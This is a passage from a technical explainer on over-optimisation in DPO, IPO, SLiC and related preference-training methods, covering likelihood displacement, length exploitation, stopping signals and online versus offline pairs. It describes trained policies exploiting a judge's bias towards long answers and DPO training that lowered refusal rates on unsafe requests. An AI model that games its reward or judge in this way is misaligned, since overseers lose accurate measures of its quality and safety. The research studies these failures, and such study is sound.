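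Changing g does not help, because the IPO loss also has its minimum at z = 0. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many solutions when one of three responses never appears in the comparisons. SLiC constrains z even less, since its total loss is the same for every z from −1 to 1.

The KL-penalised objective would distinguish these policies because their KL divergences from the reference model differ. The preference loss can distinguish them only if the comparisons cover every response the reference model could produce.

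A separate reward model trained on the same two labels could misjudge response 3 just as easily. But reinforcement learning samples from the policy as it changes, so the reward model scores response 3 when it appears, and the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Developers can also inspect those samples and scores. Offline DPO never generates response 3 during training, so nothing evaluates it.

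### The general argument

The same reasoning extends to any finite set of pairs. Let v be a vector with one entry, log π − log π_ref, for every prompt and every possible response to it. Each comparison subtracts the rejected response's entry from the preferred response's. This difference is qv, where q is a row with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. If Q is the matrix made of these rows, the loss depends on v only through Qv, so adding to v any vector u with Qu = 0 leaves the loss unchanged. The set of such vectors u is the null space of Q.

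The null space is enormous. The summarisation dataset in the 2024 experiments had 92,000 comparisons, which contain at most 184,000 different responses, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10¹⁴¹ different 30-token texts.

The proof that this matters has two steps:

1. Choose a vector in the null space that lowers the log-probability of some responses in the data.
2. Give the lost probability to responses outside the data, whose entries in every row of Q are zero.

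The loss stays the same throughout. An ordinary pair is enough for the first step, because lowering the log-probability of both responses by 5 leaves the gap between them unchanged. Where responses appear in several pairs, the log-probabilities of all the connected responses have to fall by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues suggest conflicting labels as a way to make this step possible, but these labels matter because they can give the DPO loss a finite minimum.

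Training need not do everything that this argument shows the loss permits. In the three-response example, a policy that starts at the reference model is already at a minimum and would stay there. If a policy had a separate adjustable score for every response, a DPO step on one pair would change only the two scores in that pair, and the preferred response would always gain probability. In a neural network, responses share weights, so a step on one pair also changes the scores of responses that nobody compared.

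Rafailov and colleagues built a tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each with three options, and used a small recurrent neural network as the policy. They fine-tuned it on three example paths, one from each main branch, then trained it on a single preference between two of those paths using DPO, IPO or SLiC, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often to only a few of them. With IPO and SLiC, the probability of the two compared paths could fall sharply. The DPO results were noisy. In one run the preferred path kept much of its probability, and repeated runs with the same settings ended with different distributions. One would expect this variation if the loss has many equally good solutions and chance determines which one training finds. Training on one preference is a deliberately extreme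 case, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much probability a language model would lose in this way.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in terms of uncertainty. If one response's estimated reward is slightly higher than another's but far less certain, DPO still favours the uncertain response because it treats the estimate as exact. Its theoretical guarantees therefore require data that cover every policy it might choose. The guarantees for more cautious methods, such as χ²-regularised and ensemble losses, require the data to cover only one good policy.

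### Why preferred responses can become less probable

DPO often makes both responses in a pair less probable, with the rejected one falling further. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −40, and training moves the preferred response to −45 and the rejected one to −60. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair drops from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely.

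Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that some fall is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is

−KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the negative of the forward KL divergence. It is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, even if the change is an improvement. In the earlier example, the reference model splits evenly between A and B. If a policy learns to give A, the better response, 90% of the time, the average over reference samples is 0.5 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.5 · ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.51. The average log-probability of the reference model's responses has fallen by about half a nat, even though the policy has improved.

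The forward-KL reading explains why a falling average is not in itself a cause for alarm, but it applies only to averages and doesn't show where the probability goes. It also can't be the whole explanation, because *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found falls even in models trained without the supervised step.

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They classify it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. To isolate the cause, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

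| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |

The shift in the first row is harmless, because the model still agrees and only spells its answer differently. In the last row, a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became much more likely to say "Yes". IPO gave similar results. These tests had no long responses or conflicting prompts, so displacement can occur without either.

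The effect comes from the network's last layer, which scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with a vector summarising the prompt. To widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens, training moves the summary vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

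A single dimension can reproduce the effect. Let the token vectors measure how affirmative a word is, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. The direction for "No over Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards Yes. Start with No at 85%, Yes at 10% and Never at 5%. If training moves the summary two units in that direction, No falls to 13%, Never falls to 0.1%, and Yes rises to 86%. The log-ratio of No to Never increases by two nats, which lowers the loss.

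*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, for a model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards sequences made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. Suppose such a model has a four-word vocabulary, starts with all four words equally likely, and generates three-word phrases. It is then trained to prefer "good film tonight" to "dull film tonight". If training raises the score of "good" by 3 and lowers that of "dull" by 3, the probability of the preferred phrase falls from 1.6% to 0.2%, while that of "good good good" rises to 75%. The paper notes that stopping training early enough to protect near-identical pairs leaves more distinct pairs underfitted.

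### When the fall does harm

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

where the dot is the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, relative to the size of H₊. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in the subset, the more the preferred responses lost probability. With the lowest scores, they gained.

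Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement in these tests. Preferred responses gained probability in almost every subset, whatever the distance. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance. Similar wording may still matter in some datasets, but similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses was the better predictor here.

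The most serious harm occurred when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and DPO training treated refusals as the preferred answers. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

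This is a clear case of over-optimisation, because training improved the loss while making the behaviour it was meant to encourage rarer. Noise in choosing between two refusals can't explain the decline in refusals, because either choice is a refusal and choosing at random gave similar results. When the researchers trained on more distinct, human-labelled responses to the same kind of request, the preferred responses became more probable and refusals did not decline.

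A fall in the probability of preferred responses is less of a problem in ordinary helpfulness training. Shi and colleagues trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, and scored their outputs against GPT-3.5-Turbo's with a reward model. The models performed best when they gave the preferred responses moderate probabilities. A slight fall in these probabilities accompanied more varied output and better scores, while a large fall, or a very wide gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, accompanied worse scores. Higher probabilities did help on factual questions, where variety is less useful.

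They also found that the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them, distinguishes useful variety from damage in DPO and IPO runs. Entropy rises at first as the preferred tokens become less dominant, and starts to fall once other tokens have become more likely than them. That turning point often coincided with the peak in the reward model's scores. All the scores came from a single reward model, so these results depend on its accuracy.

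### Unjudged responses and misleading features

Two accounts explain why preference training eventually lowers quality. One is that training shifts probability to responses that nobody judged. The other is that the policy learns something false from the judged responses, such as that longer answers are better.

The refusal experiment favours the first account, since the refusal was the preferred answer whenever only one of the two answers was a refusal. The three-response example and the word-order proof don't depend on misleading labels either, so in such cases a dataset with no mistakes can still lead to a bad policy.

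Length is the best-studied misleading feature. In their 2024 experiments on summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the implicit reward of sampled summaries to their length. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for a policy with 1 billion parameters than for policies with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature available.

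Length is therefore a poor explanation for the whole decline. Over-optimisation is worst at large KL budgets, where length explained less of the implicit reward, although a policy could still depend strongly on length there if other features varied more. When the researchers added a length correction to the loss, win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been steeper. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between output length and the probability of preferred responses. These tests don't rule out other misleading features as a cause.

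The accounts also overlap, because the loss allows probability to move to unjudged responses and the features the network has learned help determine which ones gain it. If preferred responses tend to be longer, responses longer than any in the data may become more probable.

Length can cause displacement even when the labels correctly favour brevity. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had the longer response on the rejected side. The internal vectors of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to H₊ · H₋. A developer who adds pairs to discourage padding could therefore reduce the probability of the concise answers as well.

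Which data would help depends on which account applies. If the implicit reward is unfounded, labels on the responses that the policy has begun to favour would correct it, provided the labellers judge them well. If the labellers prefer padded answers, more of their labels would reinforce the error.

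## Over-optimisation measured in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Preference losses allow a policy to favour responses that nobody judged, and only experiments can show how often this lowers quality. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation data. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, then trained each with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run passed once through 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 719 steps.

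At four points during training and at the end, each policy summarised 256 posts from outside the training data. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset, seeing the two in random order because its choice depends partly on position. The policy's win rate in these comparisons replaces the gold reward. Near 50%, the win rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across runs rather than from differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

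### A rise and a fall within one pass

With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small β, and therefore a large KL budget, mostly did best in the first quarter of the epoch (one pass through the data). After that, their win rates fell while the divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warms up over the first 150, so quality peaked almost as soon as the warm-up ended. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak more exactly.

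At the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did and won fewer comparisons. It also began to decline sooner, almost immediately. This seems compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly affects over-optimisation, because they kept the proxy separate from the policy. They also found that larger proxies postpone the peak, and in DPO the policy also supplies the proxy, so a larger policy means a larger proxy.

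IPO policies generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, and the largest one showed little or no decline in performance. Critics of DPO had predicted this from IPO's squared loss. It is weaker evidence that IPO performs better at a given divergence, because the policies may not have moved far enough for a decline to appear, as can also happen with a strong KL penalty.

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues, using only DPO and SLiC. Plots of win rate against KL divergence showed similar over-optimisation, so the pattern is not limited to Pythia or to summaries. However, they changed the model and the dataset together, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

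Other researchers have since found the same pattern, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common among direct alignment algorithms. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report a further experiment in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, as do Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. The table lists these two experiments beside results from researchers whose theoretical work on these losses came up earlier.

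| Experiment | Policy | Training pairs | Source of gold reward | When quality peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | First quarter of an epoch, at small β |
| Park and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Anthropic dialogues | GPT-4 | First tenth of an epoch |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Reddit summaries with new labels | Reward model | After 30–40% of the data, at β = 0.01 |
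| Shi and colleagues | Cohere, 7 billion | UltraFeedback | Reward model | Within about half an epoch |
| Barla and colleagues | Three models, 7 to 8 billion | UltraFeedback | Judge model | After a few epochs |

The peaks range from a tenth of an epoch to several epochs, so no fixed number of passes is safe. The experiments differ in learning rate, β, batch size and gold measure, any of which could move the peak.

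There is less evidence on larger models. Shi and colleagues also trained a model with 35 billion parameters and found that widening the gap between the likelihoods of the two responses in a pair eventually stopped helping. Barla and colleagues tested a model with 34 billion, mainly to show that their remedy still worked at that size. Both models are small by current standards. If the trend from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters continues, the decline should come later in larger policies, but these experiments don't establish that it disappears.

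### Fitting a curve to the win rates

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with d(a − b log d), the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well as the logarithmic formula. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using d instead of the KL divergence, which weakens the case for a common law.

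The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic are hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the formula gives 1.68 at d = 3, peaks at 1.79 and falls to 0.79 at d = 10. A quadratic that matches it at d = 3, 6 and 9 stays within 0.05 of it from d = 3 to d = 10. If the peak represented a 60% win rate, that gap would be less than two percentage points, smaller than the standard error of a single measurement.

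The formula also falls without limit as d grows, while a win rate can't go below zero. It summarises these runs compactly but is a poor guide to results outside their range.

### Length exploitation

The most visible symptom of over-optimisation in DPO is that responses get longer. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit data, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Park and colleagues trained DPO policies on these datasets, and the small differences were enough to make the policies' answers about twice as long, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Policies trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

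Park and colleagues then changed the loss to discourage this. Their version subtracts α points of reward for every token, and the same algebra that produces DPO turns this into

−log σ(z + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

where z is the gap in implicit reward, and |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. A longer preferred response gets a head start, so the policy has less to learn from it. With α = 0.05 and a preferred response 20 tokens longer than the other, the head start is one point, and the pair's initial weight in training drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Training thus relies more on the cases where people chose the shorter answer.

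The correction kept lengths close to the reference model's without significantly changing win rates. Corrected policies with a weak KL penalty wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

A single two-epoch run on dialogue suggested that length also explains the early peak. Within a tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's, and its win rate never rose above its level at that point. With the correction, the win rate improved steadily. The final corrected policy beat the ordinary one with less than 40% of its KL divergence and answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

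That account doesn't hold for summaries. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the hump remained. Nguyen and colleagues found that a length-corrected policy also got worse at summaries when β was 0.01. Removing one easy feature seems to change which errors the policy exploits first.

Length exploitation is also hard to see in the data that developers usually check. Park and colleagues fitted a straight line to implicit reward against length and found little or no relation in the dataset's own responses. In responses that the policies generated, however, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward.

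### Why accuracy and loss are poor stopping signals

Developers would like to stop training at the peak, and the easiest statistics to monitor are the loss and the preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues plotted both against win rate. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both rank pairs better and write better summaries. Among IPO policies of the same size, accuracy did not predict quality. Across the three methods, the loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

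In an experiment on Anthropic's dialogues, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as KL divergence grew, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. Barla and colleagues tried stopping at the lowest evaluation loss, but this did not select the best checkpoint.

Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the DPO loss depends on β and the policy's log-ratio margin only through their product. A run with β = 0.1 and a margin of 10 nats has the same loss, 0.31, as one with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 nats, although the second policy has moved much further. In Kruzhilov's experiments, runs with almost identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence. Pooling different values of β in one plot should therefore weaken the relation between loss and quality. This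 can't explain the result for accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

β is also unreliable as a KL budget, a problem that measuring the divergence directly avoids. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β, so a very small β slows learning as well as loosening the restraint on the policy. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate with plain gradient descent. The divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the policy barely moved. Optimisers such as Adam offset much of this effect unless β is tiny, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a smaller β did give a larger divergence.

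Rafailov and colleagues suggest a token-level explanation for why a DPO policy that ranks pairs well might write badly. In their reading, the probability that the policy gives to the next word depends on an estimate of future reward, which covers continuations absent from the data. This estimate is a soft maximum, and a smaller β brings it closer to the highest value. Suppose the reference model finds two continuations equally likely, and the implicit reward is correctly 0 for one and wrongly 1 for the other, which nobody judged. The estimate is then 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. With a small β, one error about an unseen ending is enough to make the policy favour the words leading up to it. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this interpretation separately, but it fits the faster decline at small β.

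### Warning signs inside the policy

A fall in the probability of preferred responses is another possible signal for when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall on held-out data, and win rate again rose before it dropped. A moderate fall accompanies improvement, so stopping as soon as the probability starts to fall would be too early.

The rule looks different for agents that carry out tasks with software tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks. Whether the preferred response's implicit reward stayed positive was a better guide to the best checkpoint than accuracy or the margin between responses. One overfitted configuration scored 0.01 on the banking tasks. The difference probably arises because a tool call usually has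 few correct forms, whereas a Reddit post has many acceptable summaries. A policy that makes the correct tool call less probable therefore has few good alternatives.

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a fall in likelihood had gone from useful to harmful. They used the 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, which included code and several languages. They tried six settings for each loss and took measurements every 50 steps. They used the reward model's scores on 433 prompts to calculate a win probability, σ(r − r′), where r is the policy's score and r′ is its rival's.

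Their main sign of over-optimisation is the point where entropy over the top ten tokens stops rising and starts to fall, as other tokens overtake the preferred one. With only two tokens, for example, entropy is 0.47 bits when the preferred token has 90% of the probability, rises to 1 bit at an even split, and falls back to 0.47 bits when the preferred token has 10%. Developers can't tell the first state from the last with a single measurement, so they have to follow the trend.

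With the hinge loss, a different sign accompanied over-optimisation, a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. Policies got worse while entropy was still rising, because probability was shifting to tokens outside the top ten. Output became more random, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a policy may start mixing languages.

Shi and colleagues propose monitoring both quantities and stopping when entropy falls below a threshold. This takes little compute because it requires no judge. But they identified the signs from finished training curves and did not test a fixed threshold on new runs. Stopping at the first reversal could also be premature. On the private dataset, the smaller model's entropy fell and later began to rise again, and its win probability improved as entropy rose.

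Generating responses from each checkpoint and having them judged is more dependable. Checks need to be frequent early on because some runs peak within a few dozen steps of reaching the full learning rate. Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also tends to overestimate that rate. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 3.1 points, the highest will overstate the true rate by about 3.6 points on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

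### What a win rate leaves out

In best-of-n, researchers can plot a proxy score and a gold score for the same responses and watch them separate. DPO offers no such plot. The natural proxy is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, but by definition this average is

average of β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At a fixed β, the proxy therefore rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, whether the outputs get better or worse. A chart of win rate against KL divergence already includes any information this proxy could provide.

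*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO avoids reward over-optimisation because it trains without a reward model, and that its real problem is overfitting to the preference data. The evidence suggests that overfitting is not the full explanation. An overfitted policy should get worse at ranking new pairs, but in the *Ultra-DPO* experiment the policy got better at ranking them while its responses deteriorated. Many of the declines also began before the policy had seen any pair twice.

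Disagreement between the people who labelled the data and the judge may contribute to the decline, but it can't be the only cause. In the main experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, humans labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so a policy that learned the labellers' preferences perfectly could still do worse wherever GPT-4 disagreed with them. Nguyen and colleagues used one gold reward model both to label pairs of summaries and to judge the policies, and at β = 0.01 the win rate still peaked and fell.

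On Anthropic's dialogues, the same researchers compared each policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset, using a trained reward model and GPT-4 as separate judges. Correcting for length raised DPO's win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% according to the reward model, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% according to GPT-4. The choice of gold measure can therefore determine whether a change appears to help or hurt. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain the disagreement, but Park and colleagues also used GPT-4 on these dialogues and found that a length correction helped slightly.

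Win rates also don't measure how bad the losing responses are. If two policies each lose 40% of their comparisons, one with answers that are slightly too vague and the other with repetitive nonsense, both have a win rate of 60%, but their average gold rewards would clearly differ. The win probability used by Shi and colleagues keeps some of this information but changes little at the extremes, where a response four points behind its rival scores 1.8% and one eight points behind scores 0.03%. If over-optimisation completely ruins a small share of responses, as exploits do in best-of-n, a curve of win rates will understate the damage.

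## Fixed preference pairs and freshly sampled ones

The declines measured for DPO, IPO and SLiC mostly occurred in policies trained on preference pairs collected before training began. Developers can instead sample new pairs from the policy as it changes, so that the responses it has become more likely to produce are also labelled. But those labels usually come from another imperfect proxy.

### Three sources of pairs

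| Source of the pairs | Proxy | When the proxy goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Collected once, often from other models | The policy's implicit reward, fitted to those pairs | When the policy's responses stop resembling the pairs, possibly from the first step |
| Sampled from the current policy, with labels from a fixed reward model | The reward model | When the policy moves away from the reward model's training data |
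| Sampled from the current policy, with labels from a reward model or judge that developers update | The latest version of the labeller | Between updates, and wherever an update leaves an error in place |

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches that can arise with fixed preference pairs. The responses may come from models other than the reference model, and the policy moves away from the reference model during training. Fine-tuning the reference model on the collected responses reduces the first mismatch but not the second.

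A fixed reward can become inaccurate as the policy changes, even if it was accurate at the start. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward learned from demonstrations of good answers, not from preference pairs. The reward used eight features of a response, including its length. When the researchers froze this reward and trained a policy against it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the lengths moved away from those of the demonstrations. Length had helped distinguish the policy's first answers from the demonstrations, and the frozen reward kept favouring longer answers after this was no longer true. Refitting the reward to the policy's recent answers can correct this.

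### RSO: pairs that imitate the target policy

DPO can train on any pairs, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best ones statistically would come from π*, the optimal policy that DPO tries to estimate. Nobody can sample from π* before training. Their method, RSO, approximates it by filtering the reference model's responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. For each prompt, it works as follows:

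1. Draw 64 responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find r_max, the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted.
3. Accept each remaining response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted responses.
5. Divide the eight into four pairs, let the reward model choose the better response in each, and train on the pairs with a preference loss.

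The acceptance rule comes from rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution by filtering draws from another. It accepts a response with probability π*(y|x) / [M · π_ref(y|x)], where M is the largest value of π*/π_ref, so that no probability exceeds one. The exact solution of the penalised objective gives π*/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z(x), so M = exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes exp((r − r_max)/β). This is exact only with unlimited candidates, because in practice r_max is the highest reward among 64.

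The table gives the probability of acceptance for responses that score below the best remaining one.

| Points below r_max | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 82% | 14% | about 2 in a billion |
| 2 | 67% | 1.8% | practically zero |

When β is very large, RSO accepts almost every candidate, so the pairs are ordinary samples from the reference model. As β approaches zero, it accepts the eight best of the 64 candidates. Keeping only the best one would be best-of-64. Even with a tiny β, a response can enter the training pairs only if it is among the 64 candidates sampled from the reference model. Its chance of selection is therefore at most 64 times its probability under that model, as with best-of-64.

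Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of how far to trust the reward model. In summarisation they tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. But they measured win rate with the proxy reward model itself. Over-optimisation would have raised this win rate at β = 0, so it can't explain why that setting did worse. A more likely reason is that the top eight responses are too similar to make informative pairs.

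Another of their tests does hint at over-optimisation. They ran a knockout tournament among the eight responses, which adds pairs of earlier winners to the original four pairs. The win rate according to the proxy rose from 92.4% to 93.4%, but according to a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, it fell from 71.9% to 71.7%. The drop is too small to mean much, but the extra proxy reward clearly didn't improve the win rate according to PaLM 2-L.

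RSO did better than DPO trained on human-labelled pairs in both summarisation and dialogue. But RSO still draws all its samples before training, so its pairs become less like the policy's own outputs as the policy changes. Its reward model also stays fixed.

### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh samples by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They used four datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Anthropic's harmless dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge chatbots side by side. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair.

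The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online policies, the researchers first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs. This proxy, which had 770 million parameters like the policies, then labelled fresh samples at every step. Because it had learned from the same pairs, online training had no extra information about gold preferences, and one might expect it to do no better than offline training.

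The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for both methods, but the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones at a given divergence and peaked higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but used a single setting online, so a lack of offline tuning doesn't seem to explain the gap. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment didn't test how the methods compare on new ones.

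They then tested five possible explanations.

Online training covers a wider range of responses than offline training. To test whether this matters, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. In random order, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they nearly closed the gap with online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples need not come from exactly the current policy, but they should come from one close to it.

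To test whether offline training does worse because its pairs contain too many poor responses, Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better answers, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy barely better than the reference model. In theory, this policy should be at least as good as the one that wrote the data, but it was far worse. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the data include every possible response.

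The proxy preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did through their implicit rewards. Offline policies that ranked more accurately did not tend to write better responses. Online policies ranked the original pairs no better than chance, yet wrote better responses than offline policies did. None of the policies ranked even their own samples significantly better than chance.

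IPO uses a contrastive loss, which compares two responses and can make both less probable. The researchers replaced it with best-of-2 fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of the winner. A gap between offline and online training remained on two of the three datasets. But with this loss, shuffled online pairs gave about the same results as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap.

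Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher peaks than the small ones, at about the same KL divergence. As policy size increased, the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online pairs narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may matter more for large policies.

The results therefore show that coverage and size are not the whole explanation, though they may be part of it. Closeness to the starting policy helped most consistently. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the reference model than when both came from policies that had already moved away from it. Making the two responses more different did not help by itself. This also fits RSO's result at β = 0, where both responses in every pair come from the top of the reference model's range.

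Two ways to make up for fixed pairs without collecting new ones have done poorly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares repeated rounds of DPO on improved responses with rounds that keep the same pairs and update only the reference model. Updating only the reference model gave lower win rates on prompts unlike the training data. WPO, a variant of DPO, gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both DPO and WPO did worse after training on the full summarisation dataset than after 100,000 samples. The researchers thought overfitting to the prompts might be responsible but did not check.

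### A language model as the labeller

Guo and colleagues removed the reward model. At each training step, the current policy generated two responses to a prompt, and a larger language model chose between them. The larger model compared the pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The policy was then updated on the pair using DPO, IPO or SLiC. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the larger model was PaLM 2-L, the extra-small and large versions of Google's PaLM 2.

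In summarisation, with Google's Gemini Pro as judge, offline DPO's win rate against the reference model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, the drop came after about 448,000 pairs, several times the size of the dataset, so ordinary overfitting may have contributed.

The final comparison used human raters and the best checkpoint of each method, so it does not depend on that late drop.

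| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

In a four-way comparison on summarisation, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning from human labels 6%, and reinforcement learning from AI labels 3%. The rest were ties.

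Fresh samples account for only part of these margins, because offline DPO was trained on human labels while online DPO was trained on labels from PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues used smaller labellers for summarisation, much of online DPO's advantage disappeared. The table gives online DPO's win rates as judged by Gemini Pro.

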